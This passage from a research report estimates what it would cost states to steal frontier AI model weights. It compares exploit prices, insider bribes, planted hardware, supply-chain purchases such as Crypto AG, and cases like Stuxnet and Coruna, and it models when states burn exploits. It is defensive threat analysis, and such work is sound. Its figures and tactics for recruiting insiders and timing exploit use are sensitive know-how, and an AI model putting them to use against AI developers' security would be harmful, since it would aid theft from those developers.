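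Keeping researchers at home also has a disadvantage for the state, because they lose the prize money, the practice against foreign rivals and the reputation that foreign contests bring. DeSombre Bernsen reports speculation among American researchers that the security services allow researchers some freedom for this reason. Chinese researchers accounted for 27 percent of all flaws reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023, according to Benincasa. Each of those reports helped the companies fix a flaw, so a large share of China's best research still protects the products that its spies want to break into.

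### What the state saves

The intelligence service's suppliers might save the state roughly $2.8 million a year if 1 percent of the 1,955 flaws, or about 20, are good enough to use. Buying 20 exploits at Williams's average price of $162,500 would cost about $3.3 million, while turning 20 flaws into exploits might take $0.5 million of staff time, at $25,000 each. If 10 percent of the flaws are usable, the state saves about $27 million a year. Neither sum would change what a large hacking programme can afford, since even the higher one is about 4 percent of the 2013 budget for GENIE, the NSA's break-in programme.

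Flaws that companies report to MIIT are probably worth less than this, because the vendor knows about them and is working on a fix. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that vendors took about nine days to release a fix in 2018 and 2019. The developers in RAND's exploit study took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, so the fix for a typical flaw would be out before the exploit was ready. Some flaws take months to fix, and a quick team could beat the vendor, but the reports mostly give Chinese hackers a head start against organisations that are slow to install updates.

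That advantage could still be valuable. Recorded Future (2023) found that Chinese groups quickly exploit newly known flaws in internet-facing equipment, which has given them access to a wide range of targets. Hackers can also learn about flaws early from vendors. Microsoft warns security firms in many countries about flaws it is about to fix so that they can protect their customers. A Chinese firm that gets such a warning may have to report it to MIIT, or might choose to pass it on.

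The state also benefits because other countries get fewer flaws and researchers. A flaw reported in China can't legally go to a Western broker, and when Chinese researchers stay at home, American contractors have fewer people to hire.

Chinese hackers still have some market for their work. The price list of the Nvwa Project, a Chinese broker that has since closed, suggests that researchers in China expected payment for good flaws and that prices there followed the same order as abroad, with flaws in edge devices cheaper than flaws in phones. A state that wants the best exploits probably has to pay for them in some form, despite its reporting rules.

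### How the American supply differs

The United States cannot require companies to report flaws, so its agencies find flaws themselves or buy them. DeSombre Bernsen compared the United States and China through more than 30 interviews with officials, exploit developers and China specialists.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supply | Researchers around the world, through contractors and middlemen | Mostly domestic firms, contests and compulsory reports |
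| Buyers | A few agencies with strict security and accounting rules | Ministries, provinces and cities, each with its own contracts |
| Priority | Stealth and reliability | Access, with more tolerance for getting caught |
| Large technology firms | Make exploitation harder and sue those who sell exploits | Report flaws to the state and sometimes work for it |

The American way of buying software flaws is expensive. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and the same flaw could cost $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reached a customer. Some of the increase pays for testing and the risk that the flaw gets fixed first, but interviewees blamed much of it on chains of middlemen. Small firms often can't sell directly to the government because they lack security clearances or can't survive the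 long gaps between sales.

The Chinese government is such a dominant buyer that it can push prices down. The fees i-Soon charged, tens of thousands of dollars for a ministry's data, are consistent with this. Companies also help the state in ways that no contract covers. Mei Danowski, now at the newsletter Natto Thoughts, told DeSombre Bernsen that the army has placed units inside Chinese cybersecurity companies since 2017, where they work beside the firms' staff.

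China also appears to get more use out of each exploit. In early 2021 a Chinese group began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. According to DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees, elite teams get a flaw first and weaker teams receive it after others have discovered it. The Exchange attacks predate the reporting rules, so this sharing doesn't depend on them.

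Many interviewees sell exploits or have worked on American hacking programmes, so they would benefit if Washington spent more. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, summarised the report as a case for strengthening American exploit development. The interviews are better evidence of American inefficiency than of Chinese efficiency, because the interviewees see the American system in their jobs but mostly infer how well China's works from attacks and leaks.

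China's advantage is also smallest for the hardest operations. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees say that building a zero-day exploit for a widely used product now takes 6 to 18 months of full-time work. At GENIE's average of $350,000 per person per year, that is $175,000 to $525,000 for one person. China's researchers may earn less, but they face the same sandboxes and updates. A China specialist she interviewed said the government underpays its contractors and keeps its most sensitive work in-house, which would presumably include stealing frontier weights. Such an operation would need exploits unknown to both the vendor and other Chinese teams, and a system built on compulsory reporting and sharing is poorly suited to supplying them.

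## What do human agents and physical access add, and what do they cost?

Some computers have no connection to the internet, so a state may have the right exploits and still be unable to use them remotely. Someone then has to carry the attack in, or persuade a person with access to do it. Russia's GRU has also sent people when the target was online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, it did this when remote hackers had failed to steal a password or had taken over accounts that couldn't reach the information they wanted.

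Most publicly known operations of this kind came to light only because someone caught the spies or leaked their documents. RAND's 2024 study of model weights included a few advanced state methods for which it had no public evidence, because several experts said states use them. The cases below are therefore mostly old or failed, and the best recent operations may have cost more or less than these.

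### Planted devices

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung on a wall of his residence. The carving contained a listening device with no battery. It worked only while Soviet operators nearby beamed a radio signal at it, so searches for ordinary bugs missed it. The Americans found the device in 1952, after it had been there under four ambassadors.

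The device cost almost nothing, because it had only a few metal parts and its inventor, Leon Theremin, was a prisoner in a state laboratory. The main expense was probably the people who had to transmit, listen and transcribe for seven years. If ten people did this, which is a guess, they worked 70 person-years, which would cost about $25 million at the $350,000 per person that the NSA's GENIE programme spent in 2013.

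The best price data come from an NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013. Its 49 pages date from 2008 and 2009, and nobody has established who leaked them. The Associated Press (2013) reported that the tools in the catalogue were for "particularly hard-to-crack cases".

| Item in the catalogue | Unit price |
|---|---|
| Many of the software implants | $0 |
| Altered monitor cable that reveals what is on the screen | $30 |
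| Implant for a server, added while the server is in transit | $500 |
| Network socket with a hidden radio link | $10,740 |
| USB plug with a hidden radio link | $20,300 |
| Imitation mobile phone mast | $40,000 |
| Portable mobile phone network, the most expensive item | $250,000 |

The zeros are marginal costs, since the NSA had already paid to write the software and another copy cost it nothing. But delivering a free tool could still be expensive. The first version of an iPhone implant required "close access methods", which Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* took to mean that someone had to install it by hand.

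Hardware of this kind has become much cheaper. Hobbyists have rebuilt many of the catalogue's tools from ordinary parts, and the $180 USB cable that Nevo and colleagues found on sale costs less than 1 percent as much as the NSA's plug. The two products aren't identical, but the price of the device no longer limits who can attempt close access.

Der Spiegel also reported that the NSA intercepted equipment on its way to customers, altered it and sent it on. The agency had to learn of a shipment, divert it and return it before anyone noticed the delay. If ten people spent a month on one shipment, their time would cost about $290,000 at GENIE's rate, and a $20,300 device would add 7 percent. This method suits a state whose territory or companies the goods pass through. That gives the United States an advantage over China against most Western buyers, though AI developers also use many components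 made in Asia.

### Crypto AG

A state can also buy the supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for 25 million Swiss francs, each taking half, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

The purchase followed two decades of smaller arrangements. The National Security Archive (2020) traces them to a 1951 meeting between Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, and William Friedman, an American codebreaker. In 1960 the CIA signed a licensing agreement that gave Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. In return he stopped selling his most secure machines to countries on an American list. The NSA later designed the cipher for the company's first electronic machine so that its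 codebreakers could read the messages.

At the exchange rate of the time, 25 million francs was about $5.7 million, or nearly $50 million in today's money. More than 120 countries bought the company's machines over the years, so the price came to less than $50,000 per government in 1970 dollars, although not every customer received a weakened machine. The sales revenue went to the owners, so the targets helped pay for the operation.

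The purchase price doesn't include the work of running the operation. The two services had to run a real business, mostly with engineers who didn't know who owned it and who kept improving the machines for any customer who asked. The Italian army ordered 280 of the first electronic model, received 82 and sent them all back. The NSA supplied ciphers, Siemens gave technical advice, and Motorola developed electronics under a US government promise to cover its losses. Crypto Museum also describes a chain of trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm that hid the owners.

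The full story stayed secret until journalists published it in February 2020, although SecurityWeek reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (2020) criticised the Swiss service for playing down the importance of the case even after its director had ordered a review in 2019.

Crypto AG was an unusually good bargain, and few suppliers would be as useful today because AI developers buy from many firms. Buying a large chip or cloud company would cost billions and attract regulators' attention. A small firm that maintains software or equipment for a developer would be far cheaper. The main difficulty would be keeping the firm good enough to retain its customers, as the CIA and BND learned from the Italian order.

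### The hire car in The Hague

Four GRU officers landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018 with diplomatic passports. Dutch military intelligence spotted them the next day, partly through information from another country's service. On 13 April the officers parked a rental car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wi-fi. Dutch military intelligence interrupted them that afternoon and put them on a plane home. This timetable comes from the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

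The four Russian officers had train tickets for 17 April to Switzerland, where they planned to target a laboratory that worked for the OPCW, so the Dutch part of their trip would have lasted eight days. At GENIE's rate, which is surely too high for Russian officers, four people for eight days cost about $31,000. DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reported that they also carried €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, or about $45,000 together. The total is roughly $75,000 before flights, equipment and support from Moscow. Even four times that would be well below the price of a phone exploit chain.

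The method could also be quick. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two of the same officers travelled to Lausanne on 18 September 2016 and within a day had broken into a hotel's wi-fi and the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there. Their colleagues then used the official's stolen password to enter his agency's network in Canada. No court has tested these allegations, and Russia dismissed the Dutch account as "big fantasies". But equipment the officers abandoned in The Hague held records of connections to the Lausanne hotel's network on matching dates, which is strong evidence for that part of the story.

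The team was careless for a top service. One officer had kept a taxi receipt from a street behind a GRU barracks, and two had passport numbers that differed by a single digit. Better spies would have gone undetected for longer, but they would still have had to be near the building. The men had diplomatic passports and were only expelled, so the main losses were the equipment, their usefulness abroad and the secrecy of their earlier work.

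Spying from a car outside an AI company's offices would probably not get a state close to the weights, which are likely to be in a data centre elsewhere. It might yield an employee's password, and the rest of the operation would then depend on how much access that password gave.

### Stuxnet and its price

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated network, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Yahoo News in 2019 and the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in 2024 reported that Dutch intelligence recruited the person who got it inside. Yahoo News described him as an Iranian engineer, and de Volkskrant as a Dutch engineer who worked for a company in Dubai. Both reported that he entered the plant in 2007. Yahoo News also reported that the United States and Israel asked for Dutch help in 2004, which would mean about three years of preparation. No government has confirmed either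 version.

Estimates of the cost vary by a factor of about a thousand. The security company Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten developers could have written the software in six months. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky, another security company, thought it took ten programmers two to three years. De Volkskrant put the development cost at $1 billion or more. The table converts the first two estimates into money at GENIE's rate and adds two comparisons of the attackers' costs with Iran's.

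| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2010 | Core programming team | $0.9 million to $1.8 million |
| Schouwenberg, 2013 | Programming team, over several versions | $7 million to $10.5 million |
| Slayton | Attackers' costs against defenders' | Attackers probably spent more |
| A separate cost model | The same comparison | Attackers spent $1 for every $7 spent by defenders |
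| De Volkskrant, 2024 | Development, with no public breakdown | $1 billion or more |

The low figures cover programmers but leave out most of the operation. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant, someone to enter it, and, according to the New York Times, real centrifuges on which to test the software. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, estimated that more than half of the development cost was spent on hiding the attack from the plant's staff.

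Even so, it is hard to reach a total of $1 billion. That sum would pay for nearly 2,900 person-years at GENIE's rate, about 95 times Schouwenberg's upper estimate, and is about 50% more than GENIE's entire 2013 budget. The figure is plausible only if it includes years of intelligence work against Iran's nuclear programme, some of which would have gone ahead without Stuxnet. The operation itself seems more likely to have cost tens of millions or low hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody outside the governments involved can check.

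The two comparisons differ partly because there is more than one way to count a defender's costs. Preventing an attack may cost little even when the damage and clean-up cost a lot. A review of Slayton's article for ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, contrasted an "enormous" operation with Iran's "rather cheap" security measures. The model that favoured the attackers gave them a far larger advantage in the 2007 attacks on Estonia than in Stuxnet, with defenders in Estonia spending $424 for each dollar the attackers spent. Both approaches therefore suggest that Stuxnet was an expensive kind of attack compared with others.

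The Belfer Center's brief on Slayton's work suggests that the expense came partly from attacking machinery. A thief of model weights would not have to pay for a test plant or for controlling machines, but would still have to pay to get someone inside. Because AI changes a lot in three years, a state that began recruiting today to steal a current model would probably end up with access to a later one.

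### What agents have been paid

Court cases and police investigations provide a fair number of prices for human help. They cover only people who were caught or who reported an approach, so the fees of agents who avoided detection are missing.

| Case | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer who spied for Moscow, 1985–1994 | About $2.5 million | Life in prison |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI agent who spied for Moscow, 1979–2001 | About $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and deposits | Life in prison |
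| Twitter manager who gave user data to Saudi Arabia, 2014–2015 | At least $300,000 and a luxury watch | Three and a half years |
| US Army analyst who sold documents to a contact in China, 2022–2024 | $42,000 | Seven years |
| GE Aviation engineer invited to give a talk in China, 2017 | $3,500 and travel costs | Helped the FBI catch the Chinese officer behind it |
| Tesla employee approached by a Russian criminal, 2020 | Offer of $1 million | Reported it; the recruiter spent about ten months in jail |
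| Employee of a Brazilian banking software firm, 2025 | About $2,800 | Arrest, after thieves took well over $100 million |

These payments bear little relation to what the information was worth. Ames betrayed at least ten agents whom the Soviet Union then executed, and Moscow would surely have paid more than $2.5 million for them. An agent's price depends on what he thinks he can get, how frightened he is and whether he is spying for money at all. Ana Montes, an American military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba for 16 years, took almost nothing because she agreed with its cause.

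The best-documented case from AI is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing centres to a private account in 2022 and 2023. A Chinese start-up had offered him a job as its technology chief at about $14,800 a month, and he later founded his own firm. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He expected to profit from the files himself, so no one needed to bribe him. The files did not include model weights, but he kept copying for about a year, which suggests that Google's controls on its own staff were weak at the time.

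Senior AI staff are now expensive to bribe. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took trade secrets before leaving for OpenAI. xAI said he had recently sold about $7 million of its stock. The case involves a rival company, not a state, but someone with that much money would have little reason to risk prison for the $300,000 that the Twitter manager took. A state might have to offer $10 million or more. On RAND's scale, $10 million is the entire budget ceiling for an OC4 operation but only 1 percent of the ceiling for OC5.

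People who are cheaper to bribe may also have useful access. The Brazilian employee sold his login for about the price of a used car. In 2025, hackers claimed they had agreed to pay $25,000 to an insider at CrowdStrike, a large security company. CrowdStrike dismissed him and denied that anyone had breached its systems. Technicians, contractors and support staff at an AI developer or its data centres earn ordinary wages, so the price of a bribe probably depends more on how many of them can get near the weights than on researchers' salaries. A state can also place its own people in jobs, as North Korea does with its IT workers.

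### A bribe compared with an exploit chain

| | Recruited insider | Exploit chain |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Thousands of dollars to $2.5 million in past cases; perhaps $10 million for a senior AI engineer | $5 million to $7 million advertised for an iPhone; much less for many edge devices |
| Time | Immediate if someone volunteers; otherwise months or years | Immediate from stock; 6 to 18 months to build a new exploit |
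| Reliability | Depends on one person's nerve, honesty and continued employment | The state can test it beforehand, but a vendor's fix may end it |
| Other uses | Usually one employer | Many targets, until somebody discovers it |
| Risk of arrest | High for the agent; lower for an officer with diplomatic cover | Very low for operators who stay at home |

A bribe looks cheaper on price alone, but each approach can go wrong in a way that buying an exploit can't. Suppose an intelligence service approaches employees one at a time and stops when somebody accepts or reports it. If a is the chance that a given person accepts and r the chance that they report the approach, with the rest quietly declining, then

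chance of recruiting someone before a report = a / (a + r)

If a is 5 percent and r is 10 percent, the service succeeds one time in three. If raising the offer from $1 million to $10 million doubled a, it would succeed half the time. But if the company persuaded 30 percent of its staff to report approaches, the larger offer would work only one time in four. These numbers are invented, and a service that studies its candidates first would do better. Still, a company may be able to get more staff to report approaches at very little cost, and the service would then have to find far more willing people to keep the same chance of success.

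The formula doesn't apply to volunteers. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered his services, so Moscow took no risk in finding him. A state can't plan on a volunteer, but one of the thousands of employees at a famous AI company may come forward, and the state would then pay only the reward for access.

The agent, who is usually a citizen of the target country, faces most of the risk of arrest. Officers who travel without diplomatic cover can also be arrested. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer in the GE Aviation case, when he went to Belgium in 2018 to meet the engineer. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Prosecutors can usually do no more to a hacking team than publish an indictment, as they did with i-Soon's employees.

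A state with enough resources can use both methods, as the reported use of an agent at Natanz suggests. The agent did not have to understand the software or stay for long, because programmers elsewhere had done the skilled work. This division of labour makes it easier to find a suitable recruit. It also lowers what the state has to pay, since a person who performs one small task may not know how valuable it is.

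## What does a state lose when an operation is discovered?

When the Dutch expelled four GRU officers in 2018, Russia lost some equipment and the officers' usefulness abroad. A state loses much more when the discovered operation depends on rare exploits and recruited agents. In the cost formula, L is the loss from discovery and q is the chance of exposure. Losing a capability because someone has discovered its use is called burning it.

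### What a discovery can destroy

The exploit usually goes first, and a replacement iPhone chain costs $5 million to $7 million at advertised prices.

The implants and servers used with the exploit may be worth more than the exploit, because many operations share them. Investigators publish the addresses of an attacker's servers and fragments of its code, and other organisations then search their own networks for them. Suppose ten other operations rely on the same implant and each would cost $1.5 million to restart. If the state also loses a $7 million exploit chain, L is $22 million. A state can reduce L by giving its most important operation separate tools and servers, but that raises D, the direct cost.

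Victims can also copy the tools they discover. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using a version of an NSA tool since March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked the original. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool from traces of an NSA attack.

Agents can lose their lives. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned around 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Some former officials blamed a traitor, while others blamed the internet system that the CIA used to communicate with its agents. If the system was to blame, sharing it among many agents exposed them all.

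Discovery can also have diplomatic and legal consequences. In 2020 investigators found that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had hidden an implant in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Partly in response, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions the following April. Prosecutors can also charge individual hackers, who then risk arrest if they travel. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man whom the United States accuses of taking part in the 2021 Exchange email attacks.

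### When to use a tool that may not survive

A state with a good exploit has to decide whether using it on a current target is worth the risk of losing it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of this choice.

In the model, a state has one tool that works against a target. Each year it learns the stakes, meaning how much it would gain by using the tool now. For later years, it knows only how likely each level of stakes is. Stealth, S, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the state uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state doesn't use it now. The state sets a threshold, T, and uses the tool whenever the stakes reach it. With a low threshold, it often uses up the tool on small gains, and with a high one, it may wait so long that somebody fixes the flaw.

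The value of the tool, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Here s is the current stakes, Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that they reach the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The factor w discounts the future, so w = 0.9 means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The first half of the equation covers years when the state uses the tool, and the second half covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives

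V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so that the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Take P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. If the state uses the tool on a 3 or higher, it acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average:

V = (4/6 × 4.5) / [(1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4] = 3 / 0.52 ≈ 5.77

The table gives the value for every threshold. The last column uses the same equation for their more lopsided version of the game, in which the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. They think this version is closer to international affairs, because the most important events matter far more than typical ones.

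| The state uses the tool on | Value, stakes of 1 to 6 | Value, stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 5.47 | 16.41 |
| The top five levels | 5.75 | 17.82 |
| The top four | **5.77** | 19.23 |
| The top three | 5.43 | **20.29** |
| The top two | 4.58 | 20.00 |
| The highest only | 2.94 | 15.69 |

The lopsided stakes make it worth waiting for a somewhat more important target.

The equation also puts a price on burning the tool. Using it now is worth s + wSV and holding it is worth wPV, so the state should use it when

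s ≥ w(P − S)V = 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 ≈ 2.08

This has the same form as qL, where q is the extra chance of losing the tool, P − S, and L is the tool's discounted value, wV.

The limited real data give a similar answer. RAND's study of exploit lifetimes implies a persistence of about 0.865. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, which would make S about 0.31 if the risk of discovery were constant. With these values, the best threshold for the ordinary die is still 3, and the loss from burning the tool rises to 2.7. The 312-day average includes only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so the best tools probably last longer in use.

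### What the model predicts for frontier weights

Frontier weights would presumably be near the top of a state's scale, at a 6 or a 32, so the model predicts that a state with a suitable tool will use it. Better detection at the AI company alone does not change this prediction. Suppose the company is so vigilant that any tool used against it is certain to burn, while other targets are as careless as before. Using the tool there then means giving up the whole value of holding it, which is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77 ≈ 4.15 for the ordinary die and 14.6 for the lopsided one. Both losses are twice what they were, but still below 6 and 32.

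Losing a tool that the state can replace costs it no more than the price of a new one plus the cost of waiting for it. A $7 million exploit chain costs less than a tenth of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The loss would deter a state only if the operation also put many other operations or agents at risk.

The state might still wait for a better model. In a simplified two-year version with the same P, S and w, stealing now beats waiting unless next year's model is worth more than 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8 times as much as today's. If the state is certain to lose the tool by using it, waiting is better once next year's model is worth about 1.4 times as much. Strong detection could therefore delay a theft, but the thief would then get a more capable model.

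Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving its best tools. An AI company that has seen only ordinary intrusions therefore can't conclude that states lack better tools. Axelrod and Iliev also expect that if defenders search more for flaws, unused tools will stop working sooner, and states will use them earlier and on lesser targets. When an unused tool has a 0.5 chance of still working the next year (P) and a used one has a 0.25 chance (S), a state does about as well using its tool every year as skipping only the least important years. If AI shortens the lives of exploits this much, states will have less reason to hoard them.

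The model is easy to fit to events afterwards, since outsiders rarely know any of its inputs. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the quick use of Stuxnet to its four zero-days, which made it likely to expire, and to careful disguise, which kept it hidden for 17 months. When Chinese army hackers spied on companies in peacetime with tools that victims often caught, they suggest that the army expected its tools to expire soon or its victims to be slow to react. They judged China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 a mistake because it prompted other countries to develop their own supply, but that was a trade measure, so it is weak evidence of how well states manage exploits.

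### EternalBlue

The NSA's use of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, fits the model up to the point when the agency lost control of the exploit. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had worried about what would happen if it got loose. A tool that survives years of use has high stealth, and under the model a state should use such a tool often.

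The NSA lost EternalBlue because the Shadow Brokers leaked it, not because a target detected it. The leak came in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. In May, WannaCry, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate.

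The model treats each tool separately, but a leak can expose a whole collection at once, as this one did. It also counts only the owner's gains and losses, but companies unconnected to the NSA bore most of the $10 billion. Nobody outside the agency knows what it spent on replacing its tools, so the case is better evidence of what burning tools costs other people than of what it costs the state.

### From Triangulation to Coruna

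Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, shows how much can survive exposure. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from several iPhones on its office wi-fi. It spent more than six months analyzing the attack and reported the flaws to Apple, which fixed them. Russia accused the NSA, and the US government has not commented. The attackers lost several zero-days, an implant and their access to Kaspersky's staff.

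Triangulation's developers apparently kept the code that tied the exploits together. In March 2026 Google and the phone security company iVerify described Coruna, a kit with 23 iPhone exploits arranged in five full chains. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna*, one of the kit's exploits for the iPhone's kernel (the core of its operating system) is an updated version of one used in Triangulation. Four more are built on the same framework, and the developers wrote two of those after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. The code also checks for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023. Someone therefore kept developing the framework for months after the exposure, so the developers lost exploits but kept their methods and engineers.

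Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced the kit through three users. In February 2025, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of it on chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China was using it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites to attack anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

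Axelrod and Iliev predicted that criminals, whose stakes hardly change from year to year, would use a tool as soon and for as long as possible, and this group did. But Coruna was already old. Google's first capture of it used a browser flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier, so none of the three users had much to lose if the kit was discovered. How its first owner used it while its flaws were still secret remains unknown.

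### Who built Coruna

The kit's developers wrote their notes in native English, and the kit uses two of the flaws from Triangulation. Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Kaspersky is based in Russia and was a victim of Triangulation, so it has a stake in the question of who built the kit, but its finding rests on code that other researchers can examine.

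The link to the United States is an allegation. In *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*, Jacobs reports that iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee, thinks the kit was very likely built for or sold to an American customer. Cole points to the English-speaking developers and to similarities with code that earlier reports had tied to US programmes. English notes alone would fit several countries, including Britain and Australia.

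Tech Times' *Coruna iPhone Hacking Toolkit Links US Contractor to Global Cyberattacks* (2026) states as fact that the L3Harris unit Trenchant developed Coruna, citing former employees who recognised some of its components. Trenchant manager Peter Williams sold eight tools to a Russian broker, and the article says he allegedly sold parts of Coruna. That would explain how the kit got from an American contractor to Russian spies. But prosecutors have not disclosed which products he sold, and Google Threat Intelligence Group called the kit's route between users "unclear". The Trenchant account is plausible, though no public document confirms it.

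### DarkSword and the speed of replacement

Two weeks after describing Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a second kit in *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). This exploit chain used six flaws to take over iPhones running a newer version of Apple's software. From November 2025, different groups used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The groups included customers of the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

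The Russian group's switch from Coruna to DarkSword is rare evidence of how long a discovery sets attackers back. Google and Ukraine's cyber response team cleaned up the sites carrying Coruna in summer 2025, and the group was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword by December at the latest, so the interruption lasted about half a year at most. Other users' versions of DarkSword worked on newer iPhone software than the group's did, which suggests that the group had an older copy. The group probably lost little, because it seems to have obtained both kits from someone else.

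Apple had fixed all six flaws by early 2026, but the kits kept spreading. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to criminals delivering Coruna and DarkSword to phones in over 47 countries between May and November. According to *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on an iVerify study, criminals using the two kits caused about 75 percent of infections. iVerify sells protection against such attacks and studied people who chose to use its service, so the figure may not hold for iPhone owners in general.

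An AI company that updates its devices promptly has little to fear from these kits, except perhaps through an employee's neglected personal phone.

### How much has public exposure cost states?

Governments hope that naming hackers, charging them and imposing sanctions will make the next operation less attractive. The table lists four groups that faced such measures and what they did afterwards, according to Mandiant and Microsoft.

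| Group | Exposure | Later activity |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 of the Chinese army | Mandiant report, February 2013 | Quiet for about three months, then back at 60 to 70 percent of its earlier level |
| APT41, which includes staff of the contractor Chengdu 404 | US charges, September 2020 | Broke into at least six US state governments by February 2022 |
| Sandworm, part of Russia's GRU | US charges against six officers, October 2020 | Caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022 |
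| APT29, part of Russia's SVR | US sanctions and expulsions, April 2021 | Read the email of Microsoft executives from November 2023 |

APT29 may still be active. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes a campaign that November in which hackers linked to the group used compromised websites to attack phones.

These cases support the view that exposure does little to deter further operations. The officers' salaries and promotions come from their own government, which doesn't punish them for being charged abroad. But only the first row measures a loss. The others show that the groups kept working, and nobody can tell how many more operations they would have run without the charges. Sandworm was also fighting a war by 2022, so a foreign indictment would hardly have mattered.

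The best evidence that pressure can reduce state hacking comes from China. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall had already begun in 2014 and coincided with a reorganisation of the Chinese army. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The threat of sanctions probably contributed to a temporary reduction, and it may have led Chinese hackers to hide better.

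Sanctions seem to hurt companies more than intelligence services. After the United States put the spyware firm NSO Group on a trade blacklist in November 2021, the firm struggled with its debts, laid off staff and replaced its chief executive. According to Antipov, iVerify's study still found commercial spyware such as NSO's Pegasus on some phones in 2026.

The opposing view is that fear of discovery limits how often states use their best tools, even if it rarely stops them altogether. In the SolarWinds operation, for example, up to 18,000 customers installed the corrupted update, but the White House said the SVR then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of those customers. Each further intrusion would have given defenders another chance to notice. Staff shortages could also explain the low number, as they did for the NSA's GENIE programme, but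 the SVR's operators took great care to hide, which suggests they valued their access.

These two views are compatible because public blame and technical exposure cause different losses. An indictment can stop a hacker from travelling abroad while leaving every exploit usable. Kaspersky blamed nobody when it published its findings on Triangulation, but Apple's fixes disabled the exploits on updated devices. A state has good reason to fear technical exposure, and so to reserve its best tools for a few targets. That gives ordinary companies some protection, but it gives little to an AI developer whose weights are among those targets.

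## How does security spending by AI developers compare with state offensive budgets?

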